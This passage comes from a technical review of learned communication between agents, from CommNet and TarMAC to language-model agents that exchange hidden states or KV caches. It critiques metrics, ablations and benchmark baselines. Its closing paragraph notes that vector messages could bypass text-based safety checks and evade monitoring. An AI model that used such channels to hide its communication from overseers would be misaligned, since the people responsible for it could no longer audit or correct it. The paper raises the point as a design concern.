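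In some tasks, a high score is enough evidence that messages matter. Vanneste and colleagues compared averaging with attention on a task where each agent had to count the other agents that shared its label, and an agent could not get close to a perfect score without messages. A good score is much weaker evidence at a junction where cars can see their surroundings and learn fixed priority rules, because they might do well without messages.

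### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) distinguishes two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on its observations or actions. Positive listening means that at least one message changes the receiver's behaviour, compared with an empty message.

One measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

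$$SC = \sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

For example, a car moves forward half the time and stops the other half. It sends a 1 before 90% of its moves and 10% of its stops, and a 0 otherwise. Its message carries 0.53 bits of information about its action, out of a possible 1 bit.

Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication (CIC) as a measure of listening. The tester holds the situation fixed, gives the receiver each possible message in turn and records its action probabilities. The tester then applies the same formula to the receiver's action to get the influence in that situation, and averages over many situations. If the receiver brakes with probability 0.8 after a 1 and 0.2 after a 0, and both messages are equally likely, the influence is 0.28 bits. If it brakes half the time whichever message it receives, the influence is zero, although the sender's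 consistency is still 0.53 bits.

It is important to hold the situation fixed, because pooling different situations can hide a message's effect. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, pools messages and actions from all episodes. For example, a car might send a 1 for "I am driving on" and a 0 for "I am braking". After a 1, a car on the crossing road should brake and a car queuing behind the sender should drive on. Each should do the opposite after a 0. If both situations are equally common, receivers brake after half of the 1s and half of the 0s, so the pooled measure is zero even though the message determines the action in each situation.

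Lowe and colleagues treat a positive value of the pooled measure as sufficient evidence of listening, but this seems too generous. Two cars that see the same obstacle may both send messages and brake in response to it, without either using the other's message.

### Signals that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues found signalling without listening in a simple game. In every round, two agents whose interests only partly overlap see a new pair of payoff tables, one for each agent. Each sends the other one message, and then both act at the same time. The table gives speaker consistency in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) for three sizes of payoff table.

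| Training | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random message delivered instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the second row, no agent received the other's messages, so the messages could not have helped. Yet they predicted the sender's action about as well as in normal training, and rewards were about the same.

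The cause was the shared network, whose last hidden layer has to separate situations that call for different actions. Any output computed from that layer will tend to reflect the same separation, even if the weights that produce the output are random. CommNet and TarMAC also compute messages and actions from one hidden state, so both will probably show some signalling whether or not it is useful.

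Messages also had little effect on the actions of the agents trained normally. The published CIC values look large because they include an offset. Lowe and colleagues give 1.386 as the value for no influence in the smallest game, where their formula should give zero. This offset is the natural logarithm of the number of available messages, four. Subtracting it from the reported average of 1.408 leaves 0.022 nats, out of a possible 0.693 for two actions. Removing the offset in the largest game leaves no measured influence.

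The agents had little reason to listen, because both could see both payoff tables. A separate network trained to predict an agent's action did almost as well without that agent's message as with it. The experiment therefore shows that signalling is not enough to establish communication, but it does not measure how often agents ignore messages when they lack information.

### What each test can show

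| Test | What a drop or change shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without a channel | the channel helped the team learn or act | whether message content helped, or only extra weights and gradients |
| Switch the channel off after training | the trained agents rely on normal channel input | whether they used its content |
| Shuffle messages between episodes | the agents rely on messages that fit the current situation | whether agents without a channel could do as well |
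| Replace one message | that message affects that action | whether the effect helps the team |

The second test, which replaces messages with zeros, is the easiest to run but also the easiest to misread. Lowe and colleagues point out that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so suddenly receiving zeros may disrupt an agent even if the real messages contained nothing useful. They recommend training each system from scratch with and without a channel. But this comparison can miss real communication, because agents without a channel may reach the same score through a learned convention.

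Shuffling replaces the stream of zeros with messages recorded in another episode, so the receiver gets familiar kinds of messages. Some combinations of message and observation will still be strange, such as a warning from a car on a square that the receiver can see is empty. If the tester keeps the time steps aligned, the messages also keep any information about how far the episode has progressed.

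A team trained on random messages, like the one in the second row of Lowe and colleagues' table, is another useful control. Its networks are the same size as the normal team's, but it gets no information from its channel. If the normal team scores higher and loses that lead when its messages are shuffled, extra weights are unlikely to explain the lead.

Replacing a single message is the most direct test of listening. If a car brakes with probability 0.9 after the real message and 0.3 after a substitute, the message matters at that moment. But a receiver may store a message and act on it several steps later, which a test that looks only at the next action would miss. Lowe and colleagues suggest trying a small sample of messages and following the behaviour of nearby agents over several steps.

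Researchers can also change a channel's structure to test whether it matters. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of links in their learned-order system the same but changed the order in which agents communicated. This made little difference in predator-prey, but in predator-capture-prey, where agents have different roles, the agents took much longer to finish.

### Designed plans against learned messages

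*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) compares a message learned entirely from reward with one built around the sender's plan. Two agents must occupy two different goals on a grid within 200 steps. In the first system, the policy network outputs an action and a one-bit message. In the second, the agent simulates its next three steps with a learned model of the environment, and an attention network compresses the simulated path into a message.

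The table gives success rates for agents that could see only two squares away.

| Grid | No messages | Learned bit | Message about the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15×15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

Hill and colleagues conclude that engineered structure works better than communication learned from scratch, and Kaman cites the result in support of a designed gate. The gap is very large, but the two systems differ in much more than the origin of their messages. The engineered system's plan message has eight symbols, each chosen from eight, so it has 24 bits instead of one. That system also has a predictive model and several extra layers. Its code is partly learned too, since the designers fixed what goes into the message but not what each symbol means.

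Giving the first system a larger message did not help. Its success rate rose above 1% only when the message was a single symbol with two or three possible values. It also failed on a version of the task where messages were essential because each agent saw only its partner's goal. These results fit the bootstrapping problem and suggest that the learned channel in the comparison had trained very badly.

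The 0% for agents without messages also looks like a training failure. On the 10×10 grid, both agents could follow a fixed loop through all 100 squares. One would stop at the first goal it reached. The other would do the same, but move on whenever its partner was on that goal. They would always finish within 200 steps. Hill and colleagues take the 0% as proof that the task requires communication, but this rule solves it without any messages.

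In their tests of the learned bit on a 6×6 grid where both agents could see everything, one agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after a 1. Both the message and the move may simply have depended on the positions that both agents could see, so this difference doesn't show that the message influenced the move. When the researchers replaced every message with a 0, the success rate fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%. With limited vision, it fell from 31.9% to 30.3%. The small drops suggest that the agents made little use of the channel, and unfamiliar input can't explain much of them because the agents were used to receiving 0s. With 1,000 test episodes per condition, drops of this size could easily be due to chance.

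### Baselines that drift

CommNet's success rate on the hard traffic junction varies widely between papers. In this table, the ranges from Sukhbaatar and colleagues are standard deviations over five runs.

| Paper | Cars' vision | No messages | CommNet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 3×3 | 73.1 ± 6.0% | 77.5 ± 6.1% | 4.4 |
| Das and colleagues | 3×3 | 74.1 ± 3.9% | 78.9 ± 3.4% | 4.8 |
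| Singh and colleagues | none | 47.0 ± 2.9% | 50.2 ± 3.5% | 3.2 |

CommNet scores 50.2% in one paper and 78.9% in another because Singh and colleagues took away the cars' vision, which lowered both columns. CommNet's gain over agents without messages is between 3 and 5 points in every row, so comparing gains within a paper is much safer than comparing scores between papers.

Even the ranges are hard to compare. Das and colleagues report standard errors, which for five runs are smaller than standard deviations by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$. TarMAC's one-round result of 84.6 ± 3.2% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 points. The 3.4 beside their CommNet figure seems to be the original paper's standard deviation, so one column of their table probably mixes standard errors with standard deviations.

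Differences in vision can't explain all the drift in reported results. On the 10×10 predator-prey grid, Singh and colleagues report 13.0 steps for IC3Net and 13.1 for CommNet. Kaman reports 27.2 and 37.2, respectively, though the CommNet figure comes from a single run. At the easy junction, Zhang and colleagues' one-round scores for TarMAC and CommNet were also far below those in Das and colleagues' table, while MAGIC reached 89% and G2ANet about 94%.

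### What three to five runs can settle

Sukhbaatar and colleagues' hard-level result shows how little a few runs can establish. The gap is 4.4 points and the standard deviations are about 6. With five runs each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6.0^2 + 6.1^2}{5}} \approx 3.8,$$

so the gap would have to be about 9 points to pass the usual significance test. With three runs it would have to be about 14.

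If the true gap were 4.4 points, a comparison using five runs per method would rank the two methods in the wrong order about one time in eight, and one using three runs nearly one time in five. Detecting the gap in four experiments out of five would take about 30 runs per method. These figures assume roughly normal variation between runs, which is optimistic for systems that sometimes fail to train.

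Small samples are enough to detect large effects. For example, TarMAC's gain from a second round of communication at the hard junction is 3.5 standard errors. But a ranking of five systems from different papers has almost no value when their scores are a few points apart.

*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of 29 papers, concludes that no method is best for every problem and calls for standardised benchmarks. The first conclusion is plausible, but the baselines are so unstable that the literature might not reveal a best method even if one existed.

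### Do the StarCraft tasks need messages?

Many papers test channels on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each unit is an agent with limited sight. A task that agents can solve without information from teammates is a weak test of a channel.

*SMACv2* (2022) tested the original battles by training agents that knew only their own identity number and the time step. These agents did much worse than ordinary agents overall, but matched them on the easy battles and won a fair share of some hard ones. Memorised sequences of moves were enough there because the battles varied so little. SMACv2 therefore randomises the units and their starting positions.

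Randomness alone may not create a need for messages. *AgentMixer* (2024) compared ordinary agents on SMACv2 with agents that received the full state of the game. The two performed similarly, which suggests that even a perfect channel would have added little. The comparison isn't conclusive, since a network may fail to make good use of a much larger input. *HiComm* (2026) makes a similar comparison on SMACv2, a football game and a cyber-defence task, using agents limited to their own observations as the lower baseline and agents that observe everything as the upper one. More papers should include both baselines, because judging a channel requires knowing how much it could have improved performance.

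The most thorough independent audit is *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* by Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026). They trained standard agents without parameter sharing on 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, with ten runs per scenario. Memory improved returns significantly in only 16 scenarios (43%), though these included all 12 StarCraft-style ones. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) likewise argues that many cooperative tasks don't require the reasoning about hidden information that the theory assumes.

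Tessera and colleagues also measured how much agent $i$'s history $\tau^i$ and observation $O^i$ reveal about agent $j$'s action, beyond what agent $j$ itself knows:

$$\text{PIF}_{i\to j} = I\big(\tau^i_{t-1}, O^i_t;\, A^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1}, O^j_t\big).$$

They compared each value with the average after shuffling every agent's actions within an episode, to allow for estimation error. The measure exceeded this baseline in six of nine battles modelled on the original SMAC and two of three modelled on SMACv2, so the SMACv2 redesign had not clearly made teammates' information more important.

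However, this is weak evidence that messages would help. An agent without a channel chooses its action from its own history and chance. Once that history is fully accounted for, a teammate's information can't help predict the action, so the exact value should be zero. The positive values probably arise because the estimate accounts for the history imperfectly. Tessera and colleagues warn that their estimators are biased and that the measures are statistical, not causal. The measure still seems to track hidden information to some extent, since it was positive in 20% of layouts in a fully visible cooking game and 82% in a version with hidden information.

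Some battles do make messages valuable. In one that Zhu and colleagues use, a flying scout detects the enemy and has to tell ten ground units where the enemy is. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its agents on this type of battle as well as on SMACv2. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) uses battles in which the units are scattered among obstacles. Units that fight alone usually die, so they have to find each other first. They may not need messages to do this, because they could learn to gather at a fixed place.

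Singh and colleagues' older combat task has a similar weakness. A simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy won 76.6 ± 8% of battles, although it had full vision and used the game's own pathfinding. The researchers conclude that the task is fairly easy for units that stay together.

Small changes to a task can also determine whether agents need messages. In a predator-prey task, Pina and colleagues found that agents did well enough without messages when the penalty was −0.5, but could not solve the task without them when it was −0.75. A claim that communication helps in "predator-prey" is therefore hard to interpret without the exact settings. They also found that TarMAC did poorly in some of their tasks.

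### What attention weights explain

Das and colleagues support their account of TarMAC with maps of attention weights. These weights describe part of the computation, but they do not measure how much a message influences the receiver's action.

A message's contribution to the mixture is its weight multiplied by its value. A message with weight 0.9 and value 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with weight 0.1 and value 5 contributes 0.5. Even the larger contribution may not affect the receiver's action, because the policy network may ignore the component it changes. A high weight therefore shows that a message was available to the receiver, but not that the receiver acted on it. A weight very close to zero is more informative, because it rules out a large contribution unless the value is very large.

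CommNet's message clusters don't show that messages influence the receiver either. For TarMAC, a tester could replace the value in one car's message with a value from another episode and leave the signature unchanged. The attention weights would stay the same, so any change in the receiver's braking would have to come from the content. In the SHAPES task, the tester could insert the value an agent would send from a different location. If the agent looking for blue then headed for that location, this would be strong evidence that the value contains coordinates and the receiver uses them.

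## Hidden-state messages between language-model agents

Many teams of agents now consist of large language models that exchange text and have different roles, such as planner and critic. To write a message, the sender's network turns its last hidden state into a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one token and repeats. The receiver's network then turns the tokens back into vectors. In some systems, the agents instead pass their internal vectors directly, as in CommNet.

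Language-model agents are trained before they join a team, so their hidden states already carry meaning and the sender doesn't have to learn a code from random weights. The hard part is getting the receiver to interpret the sender's hidden states. Most of these channels use supervised training or no training at all, and few learn from a team reward.

### What a model can send

Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of 18 such systems, describes three main options:

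- Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. A sender can transmit a mixture of them, weighted by its token probabilities, instead of committing to one token.
- Hidden states are the outputs of one of the model's layers, with one vector per token.
- Attention keys and values work much like TarMAC's signatures and values, with one pair for each token in every layer. The model stores all of these in a KV cache, and a receiver that gets the cache can attend to the sender's tokens as if it had read them itself.

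A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. This comparison overstates the advantage of hidden states, because a text message can have many tokens and much of a hidden state may be useless to the receiver. Key-value caches are even larger than hidden states. In a model with 36 layers, each with keys and values of 1,024 numbers, every token adds 73,728 numbers to the cache.

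*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which agents pass their whole key-value cache to the next agent. Each agent feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input instead of picking a token, for up to 80 steps. The next agent puts the resulting cache in front of its own, and only the last agent writes text. Without any training, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than single agents and text-based teams, used 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and ran at least four times as fast.

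Vectors usually need converting before a receiver can use them. Even within one model, the input layer takes embeddings, which are very different from final hidden states. In the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the final hidden states are about 140 times as large in magnitude. Different models may also use vectors with different numbers of dimensions, and matching those wouldn't be enough, just as two separately trained TarMAC teams can misread each other's messages. In *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the receiver uses its own dictionary of vectors to rebuild the sender's cues, which let an 8-billion-parameter model send messages to a 4-billion-parameter one.

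### Interlat: a trained adapter

Interlat, from Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, trains the receiver to read hidden states. It works as follows:

1. The sender writes a plan for the task and records its last-layer hidden state just before each token. These vectors, $H$, are the message.
2. An adapter, made up of a small attention layer and a projection, rescales the vectors.
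3. The receiver gets them as part of its input, between two special markers, and produces its actions as text.

The receiver and adapter train on recorded correct answers, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda_S\,\text{JS}\big(p(\cdot\mid H),\,p(\cdot\mid\tilde H)\big) + \lambda_A\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}.$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS), which is zero when two distributions are the same, to compare the receiver's predictions given the right message with those given a message $\tilde H$ from another task. This rewards the receiver for responding to the content. Like Eccles and colleagues' reward for listening, it could encourage strange reactions, so the last term keeps the predictions close to those the receiver would make if given the plan as text. During training, the researchers replace the beginning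 of the message, up to a random point, with the plan's ordinary token embeddings. Without this mixing, success on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 33.1%, and without the adapter it fell to 4.1%.

The main test is ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks with a limit of 20 steps. The table gives success rates on familiar and new tasks, averaged over three runs. The model names refer to the receiver.

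| Message | Qwen2.5-7B: familiar / new | Qwen2.5-0.5B: familiar / new | Llama 3.1-8B: familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlat | 70.5 / 65.4% | 61.2 / 57.5% | 70.7 / 70.9% |
| Plan as text, receiver trained on plans | 67.1 / 64.9% | 57.9 / 50.8% | 69.4 / 70.8% |
| Interlat, message removed | 62.1 / 62.2% | 50.5 / 44.0% | 63.6 / 58.4% |
| Interlat, message from another task | 61.4 / 61.9% | 53.6 / 47.0% | 65.0 / 63.4% |

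The fairest baseline is the receiver trained on written plans. Interlat beat it in all six columns, but by only 0.1 to 6.7 points, with three gaps below 1.5 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, written plans did better overall (38.4% against 36.9%), though Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest level (15.8% against 15.1%).

Receivers did much worse with messages from another task than with the right ones, so content seems to matter. But on new tasks, the Qwen2.5-7B receiver succeeded 65.4% of the time with real messages and 64.9% with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance. For that model, much of the small benefit on new tasks may have come from receiving vectors of a familiar kind.

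Du and colleagues also trained a sender to produce much shorter messages without writing the plan first. Eight vectors took 0.2 seconds to generate, compared with 9.2 seconds for a full message. The short messages kept about half the benefit on familiar tasks, with 66.4% success, but on new tasks the receiver did slightly worse than with no message (60.5%).

### StateBridge: a rotation without training

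*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces Interlat's training with a formula that converts a model's output vectors into its own input space. All the agents run the same model, so the formula doesn't have to convert vectors between models.

The sender writes its message, and StateBridge keeps the hidden states of the last 64 tokens as a matrix $S$. It also looks up the ordinary embeddings of the same tokens, $R$. It centres both sets of vectors on zero and whitens them, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. It then finds the rotation that brings the two sets closest together:

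$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|S_w Q - R_w\|^2 = UV^\top, \quad\text{where } S_w^\top R_w = UDV^\top.$$

The second formula is a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, so it requires no training. StateBridge rotates the hidden states and matches their mean and spread to those of the embeddings. It then scales each vector to the average length of an embedding, moves it 30% of the way towards the nearest real embedding and puts the result before the receiver's prompt.

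The researchers tested a team made up of a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge on mathematics, coding and question answering. The table gives average scores across five benchmarks for the first two models and across eight for the others.

| Model | Single agent | Text | LatentMAS | StateBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6% | 78.9% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| OLMo3-7B | 71.8% | 73.9% | 55.1% | 76.7% |
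| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 81.0% |

StateBridge had the best average with every model, though some individual gains were tiny. On the 30-problem AIME contests, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. LatentMAS did badly with OLMo3, which suggests that passing caches depends more on the model's design than StateBridge does.

It is less clear that the gains come from the hidden states, because the equations, taken literally, discard the information in them. With two tokens, the centred hidden states are a vector and its opposite. Whitening gives them a standard length, the rotation aligns them with the centred embeddings, and restoring the spread and mean gives back the two embeddings, whatever the hidden states were. The same happens with 64 tokens in a space of thousands of dimensions, apart from a small correction term. The hidden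 states would substantially affect the result only if StateBridge fitted one rotation to far more vectors.

The code may do this. Replacing the rotation with an unrestricted linear map cut the average from 82.4% to 74.9%, which would be odd if both just reproduced the embeddings. Testing a prefix made from the plain embeddings of the last 64 tokens would settle the question, but the main ablation table doesn't include that test. Peng and colleagues also describe a critic that recovered the term "koilonychia" from a prefix whose visible words didn't include it. But those words included "Plummer-Vinson", a syndrome in which koilonychia is a classic sign, so the critic could have supplied the term from general knowledge.

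### Replacing the hidden message

As with smaller networks, replacing a message can show whether the receiver uses it. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) applies this method to LatentMAS. In one test, only the sender saw a list of four made-up names and their code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With Qwen3-8B, the receiver was right every time when given the correct cache. When given a cache from a list that didn't contain the answer, it was right about 24% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With another example's cache, accuracy fell to 11% because the receiver often followed the wrong list.

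On standard benchmarks, where the receiver has the whole question, swapping caches made almost no difference. For the Qwen3 models, Cheng and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than 2.8 points, the average gain over text reported for LatentMAS. On medical questions, filling the cache with zeros lowered scores by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered them by only 0.4, so a test with zeros alone would have made the cache's content look important. When the receiver needed private facts, KVComm, which sends the cache from selected layers, passed on some of the information. The released version of C2C, which converts caches between models, passed on none that the test could detect.

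*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment carried out in October 2026. A diffusion language model starts with a masked answer and revises it over several passes, so agents can exchange messages while both are still working. Each message is four vectors of 128 numbers. The receiver averages incoming messages, as in CommNet, but the experiment has two agents, so there is only one message to average. The language models stay frozen, and supervised training adjusts only the channel.

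The researchers kept the receiver's input fixed and changed only the message. In the first task, the agents held different links in a chain of facts. In the second, one agent knew which code to look up and the other had the lookup table. The third used QASC, a set of eight-choice science questions, and gave each agent one of the two facts needed to answer. The table shows the receiver's accuracy.

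| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another example | Right message, sent once at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | not given |
| Request and reply | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 87.8% |

When the researchers changed a fact held by the sender in the first task, the receiver gave the answer matching the new fact 72.9% of the time. This is strong causal evidence that the receiver used the message's content, but weaker evidence that the agents shared their reasoning. For the science questions, training encouraged the sender's message to preserve the answer label, so the message may have conveyed little more than the sender's choice among eight options. That would also explain why a wrong message was much worse than none. The researchers did not compare the channel with text.

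Timing also mattered. The lookup task needs two exchanges, because the second agent can't find the code until it receives the request. On the science questions, a single message at the end did better than four exchanges, probably because each agent could first work out what its own fact implied.

### Learning from the team's reward

Reinforcement learning is used in language-model teams, but mostly with text messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the field up to May 2026. Of the 84 works in its collection, only C3 estimates the value of an individual message by considering alternatives to it.

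In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced C3 for teams whose agents read only recorded text, so a program can replace any message and rerun the conversation from there. C3 samples several alternative messages at one point, continues the conversation from each to the end a few times and compares their average rewards. If one plan leads to a correct answer in three of four continuations and another in one of four, their values are 0.75 and 0.25, so the first gets a credit of +0.5 and the second −0.5. Earlier systems, such as those for cars at a junction, can't rerun events this way, so they train a critic to predict the outcome.

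In a two-agent team, C3's ranking of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference that required more computation, compared with 0.29 for a trained critic. When used for training, C3 reached 82.8 ± 0.6% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 74.5 ± 0.4% for MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit, and 69.3 ± 0.9% for MAPPO, which has a joint critic. These runs limited each output to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a single trained model per method, the average gain over the untrained team was much smaller, at 2.3 points for C3 and 1.2 for MAPPO.

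C3 also gets less reliable in long chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for the first agent's messages into two halves and checked whether both ranked the messages the same way. The correlation fell from 0.64 with two agents to 0.01 with ten, because the first agent's wording had little effect on the result with ten agents. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, instead estimate credit by removing a whole agent. This measures the value of having the agent rather than whether it chose a good message.

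Reinforcement learning can also be used to choose which agents communicate with each other. In *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each of three agents picks one of six actions in every round: work alone, broadcast, query one agent, collect from everyone, pass its output on for checking, or debate with a partner. These choices form a graph, and the language models exchange text along its links. Training adjusts only a small network that selects the actions and leaves the language models unchanged. The reward is accuracy minus a penalty for the tokens used.

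The training method is QMIX. Each agent has its own values $Q_i$ for the six actions, and a central network that sees the global state combines them into a team value $Q_{\text{tot}}$, with the constraint

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

A higher value for one agent can then never lower the team's value, so the agents can drop the central network after training and each pick their own best action. However, the constraint prevents QMIX from representing tasks where each agent's best action depends on what the other does at that moment, such as when exactly one of two agents should broadcast. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) gives the central network attention over the communication links but keeps the constraint. Agent Q-Mix isn't fully decentralised at run time, because the action network also processes the observations of agents linked in the current graph.

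Agent Q-Mix averaged 72.7% on seven benchmarks with the model GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 68.6% for AutoGen, the best rival framework, and 48.7% for a single agent. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, its lead over the best rival was 2 points. Training used only 15 examples from each of three subjects. Several of the tests are small, and Agent Q-Mix's 10-point lead on one mathematics contest comes from three problems out of 30. Some baselines look poorly set up, since one multi-agent framework scored 45.9% on a general-knowledge test where the single agent scored 74.3%.

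### More information or readable messages

Text is slow to produce, but people can read it. Liu notes that a written conversation also serves as an audit log and a debugging tool, and recommends vectors mainly for intermediate exchanges between closely linked agents that share a model or can be aligned. Vectors save time only if they avoid more work than converting and sending them adds. At the cache size above, a 500-token message takes up about 74 megabytes and takes 0.6 seconds to send over a one-gigabit link, while the text takes up a few kilobytes. Vectors also require access to the model's internals, which API-only commercial models do not provide.

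Du and colleagues acknowledge that vector messages make monitoring and failure analysis harder and could be used to bypass text-based safety checks. They plotted their messages in two dimensions and found clusters for different tasks, much like those in CommNet's messages, but a cluster doesn't show what a particular message means. Liu suggests a hybrid in which a short readable statement accompanies the vectors and a cryptographic signature ties the two together. The signature would reveal tampering in transit but couldn't guarantee that the vectors match the statement. Liu cites evidence that checking only the text can miss an altered cache.
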